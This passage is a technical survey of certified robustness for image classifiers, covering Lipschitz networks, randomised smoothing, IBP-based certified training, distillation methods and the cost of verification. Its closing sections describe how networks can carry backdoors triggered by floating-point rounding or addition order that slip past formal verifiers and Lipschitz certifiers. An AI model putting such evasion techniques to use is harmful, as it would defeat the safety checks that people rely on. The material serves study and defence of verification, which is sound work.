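A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, in which case the perturbations it is guaranteed to resist are too small to be useful. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, includes the required margin in the loss. One version subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the perturbation size. The loss is then low only if the correct class outscores every other class by more than that amount.

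GloRo, from Leino and colleagues (2021), adds an extra class for "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this adds 0.2. If the two highest original scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the extra class has the highest score, 1.0, so training treats the image as an error even though the original answer was right. As Murray describes, GloRo can also use a separate constant for each pair of classes, which gives tighter bounds. GloRo computes L from the current weights instead of forcing its layers to be 1-Lipschitz. A large L makes the extra class score highest more often, which raises the loss, so training pushes L down.

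Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their loss therefore stops rewarding increases in margins that are already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

### Verified accuracy and the cost in standard accuracy

Such tight constraints severely reduced standard accuracy in early 1-Lipschitz networks, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) show in *LipNeXt* that much of the loss disappears with larger networks and more data. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by rotating them slightly at each training step. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve the length of the feature vector exactly.

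The table gives CIFAR-10 results at three Euclidean radii. AOL uses layers that are only approximately orthogonal but still 1-Lipschitz. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Weights | Generated | Standard accuracy | Verified, 36/255 | Verified, 72/255 | Verified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 million | no | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
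| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRO | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

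The largest network's standard accuracy of 92.7% is within a point of the average for the ten most robust networks on RobustBench, whose robustness is not proven. Generated data helped most at the largest radius, where it raised the verified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt by 11.6 points. Without extra data, going from 64 to 256 million weights raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered verified accuracy at 108/255, a case of robust overfitting.

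For comparison, Chiu and colleagues' verifier proved 49% of images robust at 32/255 for CNN-A-Adv, an ordinary ReLU network, and attacks reduced that network's accuracy to 63.5%. Every LipNeXt in the table has a higher verified accuracy than that at a slightly larger radius. The comparison heavily favours LipNeXt, since CNN-A-Adv is far smaller and its designers trained it against changes to each pixel value. But no current verifier could handle a ReLU network of LipNeXt's size, while computing LipNeXt's guarantee takes a single pass through the network.

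The objection is stronger on harder datasets. On ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reaches 57.0% standard and 41.2% verified accuracy, compared with 49.3% and 37.6% for a BRO network with 86 million. At a radius of 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary ImageNet networks are much more accurate, so the constraint still lowers accuracy a lot. More data will probably help only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain takes twice as many new images as the last.

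### Why changes to every pixel are harder

All these radii are Euclidean. Changing each of d pixel values by ε moves an image by ε·√d, or about 55ε for CIFAR-10, so a Euclidean guarantee of 108/255 covers changes of just under 2/255 per value. The largest LipNeXt is therefore provably correct on at least 55.8% of images at about that ℓ∞ radius, although its training did not target ℓ∞ changes. Covering changes of 8/255 per value would require a Euclidean radius of 443/255, more than four times the largest in the table.

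Building the network for ℓ∞ distance avoids this conversion but limits which layers can preserve distance. Orthogonal matrices preserve Euclidean length and can mix their inputs in many ways, whereas the only square matrices that preserve ℓ∞ distance reorder the inputs and flip their signs. Any other 1-Lipschitz layer shrinks some changes, because the absolute values of each neuron's weights can add up to at most 1.

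Suppose that each of d pixels is either 0 or 1 and the task is to tell whether any pixel is on. Two different images always differ by 1 in some pixel, so a classifier can be robust up to a radius of ½. Comparing the largest pixel value with a threshold of ½ achieves this. The output of a neuron that averages the pixels rises by only 1/d when one of them turns on, which leaves a safe radius of 1/(2d). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a task like this one, no network made of such weighted sums and ordinary activation functions can guarantee more than 1/(2d), however deep it is. For an image with 3,072 values, that is about 0.04 of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

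SortNet lets neurons compute a maximum. Each neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them and forms a weighted sum of the sorted list, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. None of these steps increases ℓ∞ distance, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. SortNet extends an earlier design from *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), in which each neuron outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored pattern.

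Sorting is slow, but training can avoid it if the weight at each position is a constant ρ times the weight at the previous one. The neuron then drops each input with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left. With ρ = ½ and inputs 4 and 2, the output is 4 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 2.5, which equals the weighted sum ½·4 + ¼·2.

The table compares SortNet with ReLU networks from certified training, as De Palma reports them. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

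| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | ReLU, standard | ReLU, verified | SortNet, standard | SortNet, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13% | 35.52% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78% | 27.88% | 25.69% | 18.18% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.17% | 13.96% | 14.79% | 9.54% |

At 8/255 the two networks have almost the same standard accuracy, but SortNet's verified accuracy is nearly five points higher. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised verified accuracy further, to 41.78%, using generated images. At the smaller radii the ReLU networks have higher standard and verified accuracy. This may be partly because the ReLU results date from 2026 and SortNet from 2022. Melis and colleagues have since reported better results for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, so SortNet's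 lead at 8/255 may have shrunk.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a Euclidean guarantee without restricting the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base network and outputs the most common class. If the base network chooses that class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, the vote stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

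σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The formula is itself a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise limits how fast the probability can change, and Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of the averaged probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-10. It uses 100 noisy copies of an image to pick a class and 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is below ½, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.25 is only about 0.80, because a finite sample cannot show that p is 1. Hu and colleagues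 object that even a small risk of false guarantees is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation required.

The guarantee also belongs to the vote and not to the base network, which a tiny change may still fool.

Adversarially training the base network does not change the formula for the certified radius, so it enlarges the radius only if the network then classifies more of the noisy copies correctly. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network poorly for this because the changes it uses are much smaller than the noise. With σ = 0.25, a noisy CIFAR-10 image typically lies at a Euclidean distance of about 14 from the original, eight times the maximum distance when each pixel value changes by at most 8/255. Researchers therefore usually train the base network on noisy images. In 2019 Salman, Li and colleagues combined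 the two methods by adversarially training the smoothed classifier, using attacks on its averaged output. The certificate does not depend on whether these attacks found the worst changes, because they are used only in training.

The dimension factor also limits smoothing. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing can give no useful ℓ∞ guarantee beyond a radius proportional to 1/√d, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes its certified ℓ∞ radii as inherently small. The Euclidean radius of 0.32 from the example covers changes of only about 1.5/255 per pixel value.

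## Training networks to be provable, and what it costs

Robustness proofs for Lipschitz networks rely on restrictions on the networks' layers. Certified training instead uses an ordinary ReLU network and computes the training loss from a verifier's bounds, so weights that loosen the bounds raise the loss.

### The IBP loss

For each wrong class i, let d_i be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound l_i on d_i that holds for the whole permitted set. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy loss with each difference replaced by its bound:

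log(1 + the sum of e^(−l_i) over all wrong classes i).

Let l_i be the lower bound on the margin between the true class and class i. The cross-entropy loss computed from these bounds is never lower than the worst-case loss. If it falls below log 2 on a training image, every l_i is positive and the network is proved robust on that image.

In an untrained network the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that training cannot start at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues, who published the method in 2019, raised the radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule in 2021 with smaller initial network weights, batch normalisation and an extra penalty early in training. Each training step takes little computation. Melis and colleagues estimate that IBP needs twice as much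 computation as standard training, far less than ten-step PGD training.

Adversarial training does not change the weight c in the pair of cancelling neurons, but the IBP bound on the margin is 0.25 − c. IBP training therefore lowers its loss by shrinking c until the bound is close to the true margin of 0.25. In a real network, it also penalises weights that separate the classes. The IBP network that CTBENCH trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a standard accuracy of 67.49%, about 24 points lower than the same architecture with standard training.

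### Why looser bounds often train better

Tighter bounds penalise useful weights less, but methods that train on them have usually done worse than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) called this the paradox of certified training. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, tightens the bounds with moderate computation by using IBP for the ranges of the hidden neurons and CROWN's backward pass for the final margin. In CTBENCH's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had a verified accuracy of 32.59%, compared with 35.28% for plain IBP, with nearly equal standard accuracy.

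According to Melis and colleagues, Jovanović's group attributed it to the shape of the loss. Tighter relaxations can make the loss jump when the weights change slightly, and gradient descent copes badly with jumps. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is

m(x) = 2.5 + ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + 2),

where training can adjust b. The second neuron is always on. The first is unstable, and CROWN replaces it with a lower line of slope 1 if its range reaches further above zero than below, and of slope 0 otherwise. With b = 0.01 the slope is 1, x cancels out and the bound is 0.51, which is exact. With b = −0.01 the slope is 0 and the bound is −0.5, although the true lowest margin is 0.49. A change of 0.02 in one number has moved the bound by a full point. Just below b = 0 the bound does not depend on b at all, so the gradient gives no hint that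 a tiny increase would help. The IBP bound is −0.5 on both sides, which is loose but does not jump.

A second explanation concerns the trained network. Mao and colleagues showed that interval bounds lose little precision on networks trained with IBP, but lose more on networks trained in other ways. Training on a looser bound puts a heavier penalty on whatever makes the bound loose. In the cancelling pair, the triangle relaxation gives 0.25 − c/2, so training on it pushes c down only half as hard as IBP does.

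The paradox does not always hold. At 2/255, CTBENCH's CROWN-IBP network had a verified accuracy of 57.11%, slightly above IBP's 55.99%. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods further, CROWN-IBP led by a large margin at this radius, with 60.94% verified and 76.33% standard accuracy. They also tuned how far training moves from CROWN-IBP bounds to the looser, pure IBP bounds. Keeping much of the CROWN-IBP bound worked best at 2/255, while the best settings at 8/255 dropped it almost entirely. The advantage of loose bounds therefore seems to grow with the radius.

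Tight relaxations may still prove useful in training. De Palma points to recent evidence that networks trained with them can represent more functions, and to work by Balauca and colleagues (2025) that smooths the loss so that gradient descent can use these relaxations.

### One parameter between adversarial training and IBP

Most recent methods still use IBP but rely on it less. They combine it with an attack, in proportions set by a parameter α between 0 and 1.

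SABR, from 2023, applies IBP to a small box inside the permitted set. An attack first finds a harmful image. The box has radius αε, and its centre is the point closest to the harmful image that lies within (1 − α)ε of the original, which keeps the whole box inside the permitted set. If a pixel value is 100, ε is 8 and the attack moves the value to 108, then with α = 0.25 the centre is 106 and the box runs from 104 to 108. With α = 0 the box contains only the harmful image, and with α = 1 it is the whole permitted set.

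CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, both from 2024, need no box. CC-IBP mixes the score differences and then computes the loss from

(1 − α)·(d_i at the attacked image) + α·l_i.

MTL-IBP mixes the two losses themselves:

(1 − α)·(loss at the attacked image) + α·(IBP loss).

All three losses equal the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and rise continuously in between. De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive. For example, with two classes, a margin of 0.5 at the attacked image gives an adversarial loss of 0.47, and an IBP bound of −1.0 on the margin gives an IBP loss of 1.31. At α = 0.5, the CC-IBP loss is 0.83 and the MTL-IBP loss is 0.89. At α = 0.01, both are about 0.48. If the true lowest margin is 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.60, so neither loss is an upper bound on it at α = 0.01.

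A very small α can have a strong effect because IBP bounds can be extremely low. If the bound in the example were −100 instead of −1, the CC-IBP loss at α = 0.01 would be 0.98, about twice the adversarial loss, and the MTL-IBP loss would be 1.47. Training can reduce either loss quickly by tightening the bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.01 for SABR and CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the values were between 0.5 and 0.7. As in IBP-R, the training attacks at 2/255 used a larger radius than the test radius, in this case 2.1 times as large.

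TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network in two, runs IBP through the first part and then attacks the second part from inside the resulting box. IBP overestimates the harm and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. The second part needs a separate attack for every class, which makes training computationally intensive. Despite the extra computation, CTBENCH's best network of this type did worse than MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 77.05% standard and 64.21% verified accuracy compared with 78.82% and 64.41%.

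Networks produced by mixed training are harder to verify than those trained with IBP. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. The verified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. With branch and bound, the original publications had reported 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. The mixed methods' lead over IBP therefore depends on branch and bound.

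### A hard-to-verify teacher and its student

Mixed training is so close to adversarial training at small radii that the two can be compared on the same architecture. De Palma made this comparison in February 2026 while testing whether an adversarially trained network can help train a provable one. The method, CC-Dist, uses knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher".

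The teacher is a seven-layer convolutional network trained with PGD-10 and an L1 penalty. The student has the same architecture and trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a distillation term that compares the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value at the attacked image with each end of the student's IBP interval, in the proportion α. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the unaltered image to the farther mixed end. If the attacked value is 1.8, the IBP interval runs from 0 to 5 and α is 0.5, the mixed ends are 0.9 and 3.4. With a teacher's feature of 2, the farther end is 3.4 and the penalty is 1.96. This encourages the student to match the teacher's features and keep its intervals narrow.

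The table compares the two. Attack accuracy is from AutoAttack on all test images. Verified accuracy covers only the first 500, with up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
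| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

At 2/255, the student's accuracy under attack is 2.6 points lower than the teacher's, but the number of images with a proof rises from six to 322 out of 500. The L1 penalty cannot explain the increase, because the teacher's was about three times as heavy as the student's. The IBP term is probably the reason, even with a weight of only 0.01, but the student also trained for longer and against larger attacks.

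A network may be robust on images where its robustness hasn't been proved, so the CIFAR-10 teacher's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from about 1% to 73.26%. The student's is between 64.60%, its verified accuracy on the full test set, and 70.71%. The student is far easier to verify, but because these ranges overlap, the experiment doesn't show which network is more robust. AutoAttack's record on ordinary adversarially trained networks makes it more likely to be the teacher.

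The first 500 images are also a poor sample on two of the datasets. The student's verified accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet64 test images is 13.96%, more than twice the figure in the table, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. On TinyImageNet, the student's verified accuracy is 27.88% on the full test set instead of 32.6%, so the teacher's 17.4% may also be too high.

Even so, adversarial training does not always rule out proofs. For the TinyImageNet teacher, the verifier proved robustness on about half of the images where the network could be robust. This could be because the network's L1 penalty was five times as heavy as that of the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, or because the radius was half as large.

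Most of the student's verified accuracy comes from CC-IBP, not the teacher. Averaged over six training runs at 2/255, distillation raised verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and attack accuracy from 69.03% to 70.62%. On TinyImageNet, it added 2.6 points of standard accuracy and 1.2 points of verified accuracy. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved, by one point. The teacher has to be robust for distillation to help. With a teacher from standard training, the student's verified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.52%, lower than without a teacher.

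### How much accuracy a proof costs

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's student network is 6.7 points below its teacher in standard accuracy and 2.6 points below it under attack. These gaps are far smaller than the ones De Bartolomeis and colleagues found in 2023, which reached 25 and 15 points. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so their results aren't directly comparable, but much of the loss measured in 2023 seems to be due to the training methods of the time. At 8/255, the loss in standard accuracy is still large, at 23 points.

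Some of the lost accuracy also came from poor settings. Certified training has many settings, including the length of each phase, the training radius and the weight of each loss, and researchers had mostly chosen them by hand. CTBENCH put the main methods into one library and searched a grid of settings for each, with up to 250 trials per benchmark. Verified accuracy rose in most cases, and at 8/255 several methods reached almost the same level, a little over 35%. But Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBENCH tuned for verified accuracy alone, which sometimes lowered standard accuracy. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, verified accuracy rose from 26.09% to 27.73% while standard accuracy fell from 37.56% to 35.97%. Which network is better depends on how much weight each kind of accuracy is given.

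They therefore compare whole trade-off curves. A network is on a method's curve, or Pareto front, if no other network from that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials with an automatic search that adjusted all settings together. Verifying every trial completely would have taken too long, so the search used fast incomplete bounds, and they checked only the best candidates with α,β-CROWN. The table compares one point from each curve with CTBENCH's result. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then verified accuracy.

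| Benchmark | Method | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
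| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

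Better settings alone raised SABR's standard accuracy on TinyImageNet by 11.5 points and its verified accuracy by 6.5 points, several times what De Palma gained from distillation. A new method that beats an older one by a point may therefore owe its lead to better settings alone. In the curves for the two smaller radii, SABR tends to give the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest verified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve, and IBP and CROWN-IBP do well where standard accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training with IBP has made little progress at this radius since it began. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP with good settings reached a verified accuracy of 94.00%, level with the best newer methods.

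Some of the improvement came from keeping more weight on the ordinary loss during training, a feature of Gowal's original schedule that later work had dropped. This helped both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Training at a larger radius than the test radius also strongly affected the balance between the two accuracies.

The search trained each network only once, so a lucky run could end up on the curve. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to half a point. The search may also have missed better networks because it was guided by fast bounds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the ranking of the final candidates by these bounds had a correlation of only 0.33 with their ranking by complete verification.

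A more general problem is that researchers in this field usually tune on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did too, for comparability, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a validation set taken from the training images. The resulting curves were worse in every case at radius 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Some of this difference may come from training on fewer images, if the validation images were left out of training. The published proofs remain valid for the images they cover, but the share of new images that could be proved robust is probably lower than the share reported in the tables.

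### Imitating the teacher under attack

The importance of settings also complicates the newest comparison, from June 2026. Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher's probabilities for x, student's probabilities for x′) + α·(IBP loss),

where x′ is an attacked version of the image x. The first term resembles the penalty in TRADES, except that the student has to match a fixed teacher and not its own answer on the unaltered image.

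In ordinary adversarial training, a larger margin always lowers the loss slightly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In AD-CERT, the adversarial part of the loss is lowest at a finite difference between scores. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's scores for the two should ideally differ by log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother. It might also help the bounds directly, since the weights can stay smaller when larger margins don't keep lowering the loss, but they did not test that separately.

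The table compares the two distillation methods with MTL-IBP as tuned by Kaulen and colleagues, again with standard accuracy first.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-Dist | Tuned MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

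Melis and colleagues report the best verified accuracy for ReLU networks on all their benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, however, tuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead without a teacher network. On CIFAR-10, the three methods are within about half a point of one another in verified accuracy, and CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in the CTBENCH library, with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT. At 2/255, the retrained network reached 59.80% verified accuracy, nearly five points below the figure De Palma reports for CC-Dist, while AD-CERT reached 65.20%. They had chosen the settings for AD-CERT and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The retrained network had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97% compared with 68.38%), but it could be proved robust on fewer images. In three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% verified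 accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but the MTL-IBP runs varied by 0.90 points, more than the difference between the methods.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT provides clearer evidence against the claim that certified training makes networks less robust. The student is provably robust on 93.98% of the test images, while AutoAttack reduced its adversarially trained teacher's accuracy to 93.83%. The teacher's true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, so the student is more robust, though the guaranteed margin is only 15 images in 10,000. The student's standard accuracy is 0.58 points lower than the teacher's. There is no such proof for CIFAR-10, where every teacher's accuracy under attack is higher than its student's verified accuracy.

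### Images that remain undecided

Certified training makes proofs more likely but does not guarantee them. On the full test set, De Palma's student network at 2/255 has an attack accuracy of 70.71% and a verified accuracy of 64.60%, so up to 611 of the 10,000 images remain undecided after ten minutes each. The gap between the two accuracies is ten points for Melis and colleagues' CC-Dist network. It is only 1.3 points for De Palma's network at 8/255, where α is much larger, and was almost zero for CTBENCH's pure IBP network at 2/255. A smaller share of IBP therefore improves standard accuracy but leaves more images undecided.

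Such networks now serve as test problems for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark named Challenging Certified Training. The competition's rules cap a benchmark's combined time limits at six hours, enough for only 21 images at the 1,000 seconds per image that many research papers allow.

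Verifying a full test set takes far longer. De Palma estimates about 30 hours for the CC-Dist network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 20 hours for the same network trained without distillation, and two weeks for CC-Dist on ImageNet64. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP candidates for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification would have taken 208 hours and produced the same trade-off curve. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

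Verification time also matters after training, because each new image needs its own proof. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to check images one by one as they arrive. A network that IBP alone can verify could allow a proof for each image in real time, but at present it would be less accurate.

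## When a verified bound is wrong or covers too little

Verified accuracy is a safe lower bound only if each proof is valid for the program people actually run. Even a valid proof covers only the permitted set around one image.

### Exact arithmetic and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. The next number it can store after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again.

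Suppose that one neuron computes

d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right, and that the margin is 2d − 1 on every permitted image. In exact arithmetic d is 1 and the margin is 1, so a verifier approves the network. A verifier that computes in 64-bit numbers gets the same result. But in 32-bit arithmetic d is 0 and the margin is −1, so the network in use is wrong on every permitted image.

The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 2 without any rounding. If 2²⁴ comes first, both ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to protect against their own rounding errors. Even so, a verifier that adds from left to right gets an interval containing only 2, which misses the 0 that a network could compute by adding in the other order.

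Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such sums into an MNIST network as backdoors, hidden mechanisms that make it misclassify images when triggered. The trigger was a property of the computer rather than the image. The table shows the accuracy of a version triggered by the order of additions, run with two software libraries. Batch size is the number of images processed at once.

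| Library and hardware | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights are the same in every cell. On one GPU, processing ten images at a time instead of one raised accuracy from almost zero to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and Tjeng's mixed-integer program, on 100 test images. All eight found the backdoor in the table but missed one triggered by numerical precision and another by a rarer order of additions. The precision backdoor worked in practice, but the rarer order never occurred in the eight environments they tried, so that failure is so far theoretical.

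A verifier can avoid these errors if the network always runs with the same precision and order of additions, and the verifier follows both. Covering every possible order is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. Another option is to use networks that compute with integers, because their rounding errors are easier to bound.

Earlier attacks exploited weaknesses in the verifier's arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed adversarial images that a verifier had ruled out. They also showed that an attacker who can change the weights or architecture can make CROWN give wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a backdoored network that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers use. When Szász and colleagues repeated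 that attack, three verifiers that rely on such software missed the backdoor. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which bounded the network without such software, detected it.

### Rounding and Lipschitz certificates

Lipschitz certificates can also be wrong when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, even though they usually underestimate the safe radius by more than any rounding error. Murray tested a certifier from Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each case, the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, gave different classes to two inputs that were within the certified distance of each other.

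But the Euclidean radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, Murray searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute the certificates of test images, and found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.4 and subtracting it again gives 0.375. In exact arithmetic almost nothing changes, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

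Altering the network lowered its standard accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but Murray found a misclassified image within that radius for 24 of them. After similar changes, Murray refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed others.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance for rounding, so that the margin has to exceed

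L·ε + the largest possible effect of rounding.

This rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It reduced verified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly, which also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image networks.

Rounding is unlikely to change published verified accuracies much for networks from an honest developer. Branch and bound is more exposed to rounding errors than a Lipschitz check, because it stops as soon as every bound is even slightly above zero. A proof that ignores floating-point rounding gives no protection against a deliberate backdoor in a network from an untrusted supplier.

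Compressing a network after verification raises a similar problem. Storing weights in 8 bits leaves 256 possible values, so rounding can move a weight by about 0.2% of its range. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can treat the weights as uncertain. With changes of that size in one layer of an MNIST network, it proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The computation grows quickly when several layers change at once, and the method does not yet model the integer arithmetic that many compressed networks use.

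### Errors in the 2026 competition

Verifiers are large programs and can contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 verification competition, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. The table shows figures from Ladner and colleagues for the main track, which also includes networks that are not image classifiers. "Credited" means the organisers accepted the result.

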